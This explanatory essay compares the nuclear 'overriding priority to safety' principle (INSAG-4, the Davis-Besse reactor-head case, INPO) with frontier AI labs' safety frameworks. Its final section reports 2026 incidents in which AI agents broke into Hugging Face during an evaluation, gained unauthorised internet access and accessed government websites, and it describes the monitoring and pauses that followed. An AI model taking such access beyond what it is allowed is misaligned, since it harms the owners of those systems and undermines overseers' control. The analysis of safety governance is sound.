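# The nuclear "overriding priority to safety" principle and the incentives of AI labs

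## What does "overriding priority to safety" mean, and where does it come from?

The "overriding priority to safety" is the nuclear power principle that a plant's safety comes before its output and project schedules when they conflict. Its best-known statement is in *Safety Culture* (1991), a short report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) that people in the industry usually cite by its series number, INSAG-4. INSAG is the panel of experts that advises the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and publishes safety standards for it.

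The principle is meant to counter production pressure, the ordinary commercial pull of output, cost and deadlines on safety decisions. A reactor earns nothing while it is idle, so every day of inspection or repair has a visible cost, while the accident that the work might prevent is rare and may never happen. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face similar pressure, which is why the nuclear principle is relevant to them.

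The idea came out of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, when a reactor at the plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. INSAG wrote the summary report on the international review meeting that followed, and Haage, of the IAEA, quotes the key passage in training slides. The group concluded from the behaviour that led to the accident that one senior member of the operations staff should have complete authority over the plant's safety, and that formal procedures needed the support of a "nuclear safety culture". INSAG used the term again in a 1988 report on basic safety principles. The term spread quickly, but nobody had defined it precisely or worked out how to assess it, and readers of the 1988 report asked for a definition they could check against a real plant. INSAG wrote INSAG-4 to supply one.

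Paragraph 6 of INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in an organisation and its people, that ensure safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". The second phrase calls for attention in proportion to an issue's significance, so a trivial issue deserves little. Taken literally, the definition gives overriding priority to matching attention to significance, which is a weaker idea than putting safety above all else.

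Paragraph 21 is blunter. INSAG wanted the policy statement of the operating organization, the body that runs a plant and is formally responsible for its safety, to give safety "utmost priority, overriding if necessary the demands of production or project schedules". In paragraph 71, it asked only that the same statement acknowledge that concern for safety "may on occasion override production objectives". Safety wins any real conflict under the first version, but the second is compatible with safety usually losing. INSAG gave no reason for the change, and loose drafting seems a more likely explanation than a deliberate retreat. Neither paragraph contains a test for when an override becomes necessary.

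The group also accepted that no plant could be perfectly safe. In paragraph 68 it described good regulators as people who set standards for "appropriate levels of safety while recognizing the inevitable residual risk".

### Three readings and a late restart

These wordings can be read as at least three different rules, which lead to different decisions (the labels are not INSAG's). On the absolute reading, any gain in safety outranks any gain in output. On the threshold reading, an operator may pursue output only while the plant meets set safety limits, and no gain in output justifies an exception. On the weighing reading, safety is one heavily weighted consideration among others.

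An invented example separates them. A reactor is ready to restart after maintenance when an engineer proposes one more inspection. It would take 5 days, and the idle plant loses $1 million a day, so the inspection costs $5 million. It would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by 1 in 100,000. The expected gain is therefore

$100 billion × 1/100,000 = $1 million.

A manager who simply compares the two sums restarts the reactor. But the weighing reading allows the manager to give safety extra weight, and the decision depends on how much. If the manager counts a dollar of accident losses as worth more than five dollars of lost output, the inspection goes ahead. INSAG proposed no weight, so two managers could both claim to follow the principle and make opposite decisions.

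On the absolute reading, the plant should do the inspection, because any reduction in risk outweighs any amount of electricity. It should also do a second inspection that cut the risk by 1 in a billion, and then a third. Because a shut reactor is nearly always safer than a running one, a plant that followed this rule strictly would hardly ever run.

Under the threshold reading, the manager must ask whether restarting without the inspection would breach a safety limit. If the plant's operating rules require a check on that component before startup, the reactor stays shut down, even if the delay would cost $500 million. If the plant meets all its limits, the operator may restart. Whoever set the limits still had to do something like the arithmetic, but they did it in advance and were not the manager whose restart is running late.

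Of the three readings, the threshold reading fits INSAG-4 best. The absolute reading is inconsistent with the words "if necessary" and with the acceptance of residual risk. It also conflicts with the report's appendix, where INSAG asks whether regulators have a "predictable and logical process" for issues that involve both safety and economics, and how much production has been lost because of their own unclear rules. Those questions and paragraph 71 could support the weighing reading. But that reading fits poorly with "utmost priority" and with the group's description of safety as "a primary objective", because giving safety a heavy weight only makes it prevail more often, and doesn't make it override other considerations. A safety limit does override them, while still allowing economics to influence choices within the limit. The appendix also supports the threshold reading: INSAG asks whether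 staff can list recent violations of the plant's operating limits and explain what anyone has done to prevent a repeat.

A threshold rule does not fit INSAG's principle perfectly. INSAG never stated such a rule, and it asked staff to go beyond the strict implementation of good practices and to keep a questioning attitude. A plant whose staff were content to stay just inside its limits would fall short of that.

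The principle also has a weakness under any reading. If attention must match significance, someone has to judge significance first. A manager under production pressure can therefore put production first without defying the principle, by deciding that the safety issue is minor.

### The machinery behind the rule

Much of INSAG-4 describes arrangements that would make such a decision harder to make or hide. The group wrote in the present tense, as if every plant already had these arrangements, but explained in paragraph 15 that it was describing the circumstances it wished to promote.

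In INSAG's account, large organisations have an independent internal unit that oversees nuclear safety (paragraphs 27 and 28). The unit scrutinises practice at the plant and reports to senior management, with the same standing as the other main functions. When a restart is late, executives therefore hear about the open safety issue from someone outside production, though INSAG did not give the unit a veto.

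People at a short-staffed plant can start taking shortcuts without anyone deciding to, so INSAG asked in paragraphs 29 and 30 for enough experienced staff to do safety work "without undue haste or pressure", and for enough money to train and equip them. Under paragraph 48, incentives should depend on safety performance as well as production, so that they don't encourage high output at the expense of safety. This is a modest requirement, because a bonus scheme with a large payment for output and a token one for safety would technically satisfy it and still encourage people to put output first. INSAG also said that managers should treat errors mainly as experience to learn from, and should not punish people in ways that teach them to conceal mistakes.

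The late restart in the invented example also appears in INSAG-4. Paragraph 81 describes managers taking opportunities to show that they will put safety before production if necessary, for example by talking with staff about a restart delayed for safety reasons. In the appendix, INSAG asks whether managers use such a delay "to illustrate that safety comes first". This approach is sound because a policy statement costs nothing to issue, while staff can see what five idle days cost and will draw their own conclusions about the company's real priorities.

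Some pressure comes from outside the plant, and managers can do little about it. INSAG therefore put duties on governments as well (paragraphs 17 and 67). Governments should give regulators sufficient staff, funds and powers, and protect them from undue interference, including from bodies with less direct responsibility for nuclear safety. Primary responsibility still rests with the operating organization (paragraph 68). Economic regulators should also bear in mind that decisions made on purely economic grounds could harm reactor safety (paragraph 69). For example, a tariff authority that reduces a plant's income creates production pressure that the plant's internal safety unit cannot remove.

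INSAG predicted in the summary that everyone who worked on nuclear safety would respond to the description by saying "But this is what we do already". It therefore added an appendix of well over a hundred questions, meant for self-examination and expressly not as a yes/no checklist. Many of them call for examples, which are harder to produce than assurances. The questions include how often production interferes with scheduled training, whether anyone can name a promotion that depended on the candidate's attitude to safety, and whether managers discuss with staff how they resolved apparent conflicts between safety and cost. A company with a fine policy statement and no examples would learn something from trying to answer honestly, but INSAG-4 provides no way to check whether the answers are honest.

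### Later wordings, and which of them bind

INSAG-4 is not legally binding. The IAEA issued it as the independent work of an expert group, outside the standards that the agency's Board of Governors approves. Three years later, states addressed the subject in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty that binds the countries that join it. Article 10 requires each of them to take "appropriate steps" to ensure that organisations directly involved with nuclear installations have policies that "give due priority to nuclear safety". "Due" priority is the priority that safety deserves, so the treaty keeps the proportional part of INSAG's definition but omits "overriding".

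Other articles of the treaty give some support to both the weighing and the threshold readings. Under Article 6, states should plan to shut down existing plants that operators cannot bring up to standard as soon as practically possible, but the timing may take account of energy supply, the alternatives and the economic impact. Under Article 15, radiation exposure must be as low as "reasonably achievable", which allows states to consider cost, but no individual may receive more than the national dose limit, whatever it costs to comply.

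Enforcement of the treaty is light, and there are no penalties. The parties describe it in the preamble as an "incentive Convention". Each state reports on what it has done, and the others discuss the report at review meetings no more than three years apart. The parties keep the debates confidential but publish a summary. Two states that disagree about what the treaty requires must consult each other.

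INSAG's own language became stronger. *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (INSAG-15), published by the IAEA in 2002, repeats the 1991 definition but also calls for the top of an organisation to put safety "clearly and unequivocally in first place", and warns of the consequences of failing to give safety "absolute priority". Its practical advice is less extreme than these phrases sound. Staff should stop when they have a reasonable doubt about safety, and managers should back them "even if this leads to delays or some loss of production". This gives the benefit of the doubt to the person with the safety concern, a point on which INSAG-4 is vague. In the restart example, it would help an engineer who had a specific worry about a component, but do much less for one who merely thought that another look could not hurt.

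The IAEA's safety standards sit between the treaty and the expert reports. They consist of fundamentals, requirements, which use the verb "shall", and guides, which use "should". According to a notice in INSAG-15, the standards bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists, and otherwise each state may choose whether to adopt them. Some of the wording is very strong. *The Management System for Nuclear Installations*, an IAEA guide, states that safety "shall be paramount within the management system, overriding all other demands", without the qualifier "if necessary".

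The IAEA has also widened its definition of safety culture. In the version that ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) takes from the IAEA's 2016 requirements on leadership and management, "protection and safety" replaces "nuclear plant safety", so the definition also covers radiation protection outside power plants. The change predates 2016, since an IAEA conference presentation (2016) attributed the same wording to the agency's 2007 glossary. The wider definition keeps both the overriding priority and the attention warranted by significance, so the tension between them remains. The IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2026) gives advice on meeting the 2016 requirements.

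The IAEA sent member states a draft revision of its *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* for comment. The draft's fifth requirement is that operating organizations rank safety above everything else in their policies, "overriding the demands of production and project schedules". It also omits the qualifier "if necessary". The draft forbids operators to exceed a plant's operational limits intentionally. If circumstances make it necessary to run outside them, the operator must have formal instructions based on a safety analysis, get the licensed shift supervisor's approval and report to the regulator. The draft does not list lost revenue as a ground for doing so. These provisions come closer to an explicit threshold rule than anything in INSAG-4.

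These requirements become legally binding through national law. According to the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022), many member states have used the existing version of the requirements as a reference for their own regulations. The Convention also requires its parties to run a licensing system that can suspend or revoke licences. An operator that puts output ahead of safety therefore risks its licence only where its government has written the priority into rules that a regulator can enforce.

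## Has the principle held against production pressure in nuclear power?

The United States writes safety limits into its reactor licences, so it is a fair place to test the principle. In 2001 the licence of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, allowed no leakage through the metal boundary that holds the reactor's cooling water. If staff identified such a leak, they had to shut the plant down completely within 30 hours. The rule was very clear, but the plant probably broke it for years.

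### The hole in the reactor head

A steel lid about six inches thick, called the vessel head, sits on top of the reactor. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles pass through it to guide the control rods, which operators use to stop the nuclear reaction. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel, so the lid has a thin stainless steel lining on the inside. Water that escapes through a cracked nozzle can corrode the lid from the unlined outside.

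After more than 120 interviews, investigators from the plant's operator, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), compiled the warning signs in *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002). In 1996 staff found mounds of boric acid on the lid and left them there. In 1998 an uneven layer with fist-sized lumps covered most of the lid, and staff removed only part of it. By 2000 the deposits had flowed like lava through the openings around the lid. Staff normally changed the filters on the radiation monitors once a month, but at times the filters lasted only a day or two. In 1999 the filters contained rust. The engineers did not consider the lid as a possible source, and the plant installed extra air filters to remove the rust.

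The regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also missed the signs. One of its inspectors was shown the rust and acid on the lid during the 2000 refuelling, according to the audit agency of the US Congress (GAO, 2004).

Meanwhile, the operators of four other reactors had found cracked nozzles. Some cracks ran around the nozzle, and if one went all the way round, the pressure could eject the nozzle and drain cooling water from the reactor. In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of the twelve most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, which required shutting down the reactors. By November ten had inspected or agreed to, and another got a 19-day extension. FENOC wanted to wait until its planned refuelling on 30 March 2002.

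The NRC's Inspector General (2002) reported in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* that FENOC's managers then told officials about the cost of an extra shutdown, the winter power supply in Ohio and the shortage of inspection equipment. The NRC's staff were not persuaded at first, because all six other reactors of the same make had cracks. They drafted a shutdown order, and the director of the NRC's reactor office wrote that running into 2002 without an inspection was "unacceptable".

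On about 27 November a senior NRC manager, on the director's instructions, asked FENOC's president what the company could offer to avoid the order. FENOC offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor 7°F cooler and take some extra precautions in the control room. NRC staff met the next day to vote on the offer, and three of them still wanted to issue the order. The official in charge then asked them instead whether a nozzle ejection or other serious event was likely before 16 February. Everyone agreed it was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order. Nobody kept minutes, and the agency took a year to write down its reasons.

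A plant can be in breach of its licence and still be very unlikely to have an accident in the next six weeks, so it was much easier for FENOC to meet a test of short-term accident risk than one of licence compliance.

FENOC shut the reactor down in February and found cracks in five nozzles. On 5 March, workers repairing them found a cavity in the lid about 5 inches long, 4 to 5 inches wide and 6 inches deep. Acid had eaten through the ordinary steel. Only the lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back the cooling water, which it was not designed to do, according to *Lessons-Learned From Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC task force's findings. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the damage the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

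The Inspector General concluded that a desire to limit FENOC's losses drove the delay "in large part", and that the NRC had informally begun to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The five commissioners rejected almost all of this in the NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003). They replied that the NRC considers cost only once safety is assured, that its experts had agreed the extra weeks were safe, and that the cracks fell within the range the experts had predicted. They thought it unfair to judge the decision by the corrosion, because nobody at the agency had known about it at the time.

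The commissioners were right about hindsight, but their answer on the standard of proof is less convincing. FENOC itself estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking, and a single identified leak would have closed the plant. But nobody could confirm a leak without shutting down to look. In a case like this, a threshold rule works only if the operator has to show that it is within the limit. The NRC could have required this, since it can act whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" of safety, and its lawyers had cleared the order.

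No one involved rejected the principle. The director told the Inspector General that safety "is always paramount", and FENOC's president said the company would have shut down the plant after just a telephone call from the NRC.

FENOC's own investigators concluded that, from the mid-1990s, managers had focused on production and taken the minimum action needed to satisfy regulators. Staff assumed that problems "were not serious unless they were proven to be", which is close to what the Inspector General found at the NRC. Senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety, the imbalance INSAG had warned about in 1991, although the investigators listed this as an additional observation rather than a root cause. They also found that the plant's existing procedures would have prevented the serious damage if people had followed them.

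The NRC thought even this account understated the problem. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency replied that FENOC's attitude to nozzle cracking had been that it "can't happen".

In its restart plan that September, FENOC (2002) promised that safety would "take precedence over other objectives, such as cost and production". The reactor did not restart until March 2004.

### When safety pays

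FENOC had tried to avoid an extra shutdown and ended up with a reactor that produced nothing for two years. An owner who expects that outcome has a selfish reason to be careful. In the earlier invented example, the extra inspection cost $5 million in lost output. Suppose that skipping it leaves a 1 in 100 chance that the regulator later finds a fault and closes the plant for two years. At $1 million a day, the expected loss is

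$730 million × 1/100 = $7.3 million.

A manager who cares only about money now does the inspection. If the regulator is weak and never closes plants, that reason disappears.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested whether owners respond to this incentive. Around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared the change in safety records at the plants that were sold with the change at other plants over the same period. This accounts for nationwide trends and fixed differences between plants, but not for every other reason the two groups' safety records might have changed differently.

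If anything, safety improved at the plants under new ownership. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that signal a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the more cautious conclusion is that safety did not get worse. Output rose at the same time, by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that Hausman cites.

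Her explanation is that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of profit during an outage. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose. Hausman notes that the mechanism needs a regulator able to close unsafe plants, and that it may fail at a plant near the end of its life, because the owner has little future profit to protect. She adds that the law limits owners' liability for a catastrophe, so their private incentive to prevent one is too weak anyway. No one can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume that it moves with the smaller events she could count. Those counts would not have included a cavity growing unnoticed under a crust of boric acid.

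Davis-Besse shows another way profit and safety can conflict. The cost of an early shutdown was certain and immediate, while the damage was hidden. FENOC's managers did not believe the damage existed, so the threat of a long closure did not deter them.

If beliefs matter this much, it would help to measure them before something goes wrong. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tried to do this using 2,876 survey responses from 63 US nuclear sites, about 46 per site. They compared each site's average score with eleven indicators, both at the time of the survey and a year later. The indicators included emergency reactor shutdowns, inspection findings, human errors and lost output.

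The researchers expected correlations of 0.2 to 0.3, which would mean that survey scores accounted for 4 to 9 percent of the variation between plants. They found statistically significant relationships with several of the indicators. With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to pass the usual two-sided test, so those relationships were probably modest but real, though about one of the 22 they tested could have passed by chance.

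The study doesn't establish causation. Workers at a plant with frequent breakdowns may rate its culture poorly because of the breakdowns. Some of the indicators also depend on inspectors' judgements about matters closely related to culture, which would produce a correlation even if culture had no effect on the equipment. All three researchers worked for the NRC or for the industry's own safety body, which gave them unusual access but also a stake in the idea.

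### Policing by peers

That body is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US power companies founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC's investigators had concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were "management problems" rather than hardware, as Alexander (2004) recounts in *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry*. The companies had also learned that an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them, which is why Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

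INPO inspects and rates each plant roughly every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other companies. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them among chief executives, who have to sit with their peers while INPO's leaders discuss who is doing badly. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating also costs money. Rees argued that the shame mattered a great deal, because the executives cared what their peers thought. The inspectors also knew the work well enough to see through excuses.

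His account of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows the limits of peer pressure without the government. INPO criticised the plant for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. After learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, which stopped it from earning money. INPO then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, which helped to remove the company's chairman and president in early 1988.

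*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) treats nuclear power and aviation as industries where voluntary industry consortia have been key to better safety. Peach Bottom suggests that "voluntary" is slightly misleading for the nuclear version. INPO's secrecy makes its effect hard for outsiders to check. Its inspections did not prevent the Davis-Besse incident. EHS Today reported that the NRC's task force blamed the plant, the NRC and the wider industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience elsewhere.

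### The sceptics and the safety record

Some scholars doubt that organisations built to produce something can ever put safety first. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in systems as complex and tightly linked as a reactor, small failures will eventually combine in ways no operator can foresee, however sincerely everyone tries to prevent accidents. He also stressed that the people who make the decisions and take the profits are often not the ones who suffer in an accident. The political scientist Scott Sagan took up the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with US nuclear weapons. Few organisations have had a better reason to put safety first than those handling these weapons, yet Sagan found that other goals kept competing with safety, and that officials who feared blame had reasons to hide or reinterpret failures rather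 than learn from them.

The industry's US trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), says that worker safety, public safety and reliability all improved over two decades. It credits the companies' own culture, INPO and a strong independent NRC. No US commercial reactor has melted down since 1979.

This is good evidence that production does not always take priority over safety. The behaviour of most of the twelve owners in 2001 is also good evidence, although some already had shutdowns planned. The evidence about rare disasters is weaker. US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of having no meltdowns in that time. The NRC's benchmark is 1 in 10,000, so the record is too short to show that the plants meet it. The record also leaves out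 other countries, including Japan, where three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

### Pressure on the rules since 2025

The dispute at Davis-Besse was about one deadline at one plant. More recently, pressure for output has extended to the rules, partly because AI companies want large amounts of electricity for their data centres. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to reform the NRC. It set an 18-month deadline for decisions on applications to build and run new reactors, and required the NRC to reconsider two foundations of radiation protection: the assumption that any dose does harm in proportion to its size, and the rule that exposure must be as low as reasonably achievable. It also required the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security alongside safety in its licensing.

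The government argues that excessive caution also does harm. According to the order, the NRC has authorised few new reactors since 1978, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. The president argued that the agency had guarded against remote risks without enough regard for the economic and geopolitical harm of doing so, and that its radiation models lacked a sound scientific basis. The order listed AI among the industries that need the power, and set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050.

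Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, that a long-established safety system is being weakened for the sake of an AI arms race that they consider largely a pretext. They write that AI companies want 5 to 50 more gigawatts by 2028, but that a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. The companies cannot shorten construction enough to meet that date, so the pressure to move faster falls on licensing. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the government is reconsidering the radiation rules without well-tested replacements and making the regulator less independent. They also worry about AI companies investing in the nuclear firms that will supply them, and about language models drafting licensing documents, because engineers come to understand their plant partly by writing its safety argument.

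The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Whether very small doses do harm is a real scientific question, and a looser dose rule would not permit anyone to run a reactor with a leaking lid. Demand from data centres could help safety at existing plants because, on Hausman's logic, an owner who expects decades of profit has more reason to pay for repairs, although each day of shutdown also costs more. The deadlines and the instruction to consider economic benefits are more worrying, because a regulator has to hold to its limits when an operator is in a hurry and the evidence is incomplete. The NRC struggled to do that with one plant in November 2001, when it was under no presidential order to move faster.

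## How do AI labs' safety commitments compare with the nuclear principle?

Davis-Besse's operator probably broke a limit that the government had written into its licence. AI labs mostly write their own limits in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among the features they share. INSAG was writing about reactors, so matching its principle to these policies takes some interpretation.

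### What the labs promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). OpenAI may not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development too. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

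The framework does not mention revenue or launch dates, either as something that safety overrides or as grounds for an exception. The closest it comes is telling the company's safety advisers to try to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. INSAG might not have objected, since it also worried about losing production needlessly. The vagueness of "sufficiently" is a bigger problem. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify a required level of assurance.

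At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a launch. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but top management appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The safety unit INSAG described had no veto either, but INSAG wanted it to be independent. Independence is hard for people appointed by the executive who decides on the launch.

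OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if it first confirms that a rival has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, which is easy if the rival has almost none.

A nuclear operator could not use a neighbouring plant's leak as a reason to loosen its own leak limit. There is some logic to treating AI labs differently. Two leaking reactors are more dangerous than one, but a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one unguarded model, so a second may add little danger. This argument is much weaker for models that act against their developers' wishes, because each additional model is a new source of danger, as a second leaking reactor would be.

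The clause dates from April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". The company explained that the low and medium labels had made no practical difference to its work, and that its own safeguards would achieve less if a rival released an unsafe model.

In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy new laws, and said that its older framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Under the new document, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. The document has no clause about rivals. It also covers smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

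Anthropic weakened its stopping rule more openly. It had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to manage them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises a delay only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It justified the change by arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It also promised regular public risk reports.

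Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company's internal governance bodies review the safeguards before release. The framework presents its measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and Google DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This makes the whole policy conditional on rivals, and it lacks the specific tests that OpenAI must meet before lowering a safeguard.

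### What outsiders can enforce

The terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, come closest to INSAG's wording. On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee at the controlling nonprofit can order the company to halt a release.

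On paper, OpenAI's commitment is stronger than "overriding if necessary" because it excludes profit from the decision. But it applies only once someone has classified a matter as a safety issue, a weakness it shares with INSAG's definition. Race pressure can also affect decisions through OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who sincerely believes that humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead can vote for a risky release without considering shareholders.

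California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set a level of acceptable risk, so a lab with a vague framework has few specific commitments it could break. For OpenAI, the law applies to the governance framework, which does not contain the clause about rivals.

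OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives them a way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must define acceptable risk in advance and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risk acceptable. They must also give the people who manage risk adequate resources and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. The code also addresses incentives by calling on companies to discourage excessive risk-taking. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

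Both regimes let the developer decide how much risk to accept, whereas the NRC must approve the limits for a US reactor. The table applies five of INSAG-4's tests to the labs.

| INSAG-4 test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statement that safety overrides schedule | None in its frameworks, but directors must ignore profit on safety issues | None in its policy; promises delay only under set conditions | None in its framework |
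| Independent safety unit with access to the top | Advisory group reports to top management, which appoints it | Responsible Scaling Officer, with access to the board | Internal review bodies |
| Rewards not tied to output alone | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public |
| Adequate resources | Management must fund the framework; no minimum | No minimum in its policy | No minimum in its framework |
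| Outside review | Optional in its frameworks; embedded pilot since November 2026 | For some risk reports | At the company's discretion |

The third row deserves more attention than it gets, because senior managers at Davis-Besse earned bonuses that favoured production, and outsiders cannot tell whether the labs have the same problem. Many AI researchers hold shares or options in their employers, which would give them a personal stake in a fast launch even without pressure from managers.

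OpenAI is trying to improve on the last row. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. It includes conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. This is a little like INPO's plant inspections, though an insurer and a government regulator backed INPO's inspectors.

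Of the three readings of the nuclear principle, OpenAI's policies come closest to the threshold reading. The company may develop and sell models only while it meets certain limits, and the policies don't list high revenue as an excuse for breaching them. But this is a soft version of the rule, because the company sets the limits, judges whether it has met them and can relax them if a rival misbehaves. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar structure but commits the company to less. Anthropic's 2026 policy is nearer to the weighing reading, because whether the company delays depends partly on its position in the race.

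### The stops of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restored them one by one as it tightened security.

A second problem followed within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continued the rest.

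OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra results as reasons, so the pause was partly a response to an incident and partly a precaution. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, while smaller runs and tests went ahead. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety.

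OpenAI did not give a cost for the pause, but it said the new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of what is used to run the models it covers. The company will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The monitoring rules correctly place the burden of proof on those who want to continue the work. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At Davis-Besse, the burden was wrongly on those who wanted to shut the reactor down. OpenAI also treated Astra as potentially Critical before it had proof.

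It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule. The framework requires a halt only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced new controls when it announced the danger, so it could argue that the condition for a full halt never arose. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But when *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, it still directed readers to the April 2025 version. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra that month, with extra safeguards.

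The next pause clearly followed an incident. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had also disclosed agents accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company still launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, during the pause.

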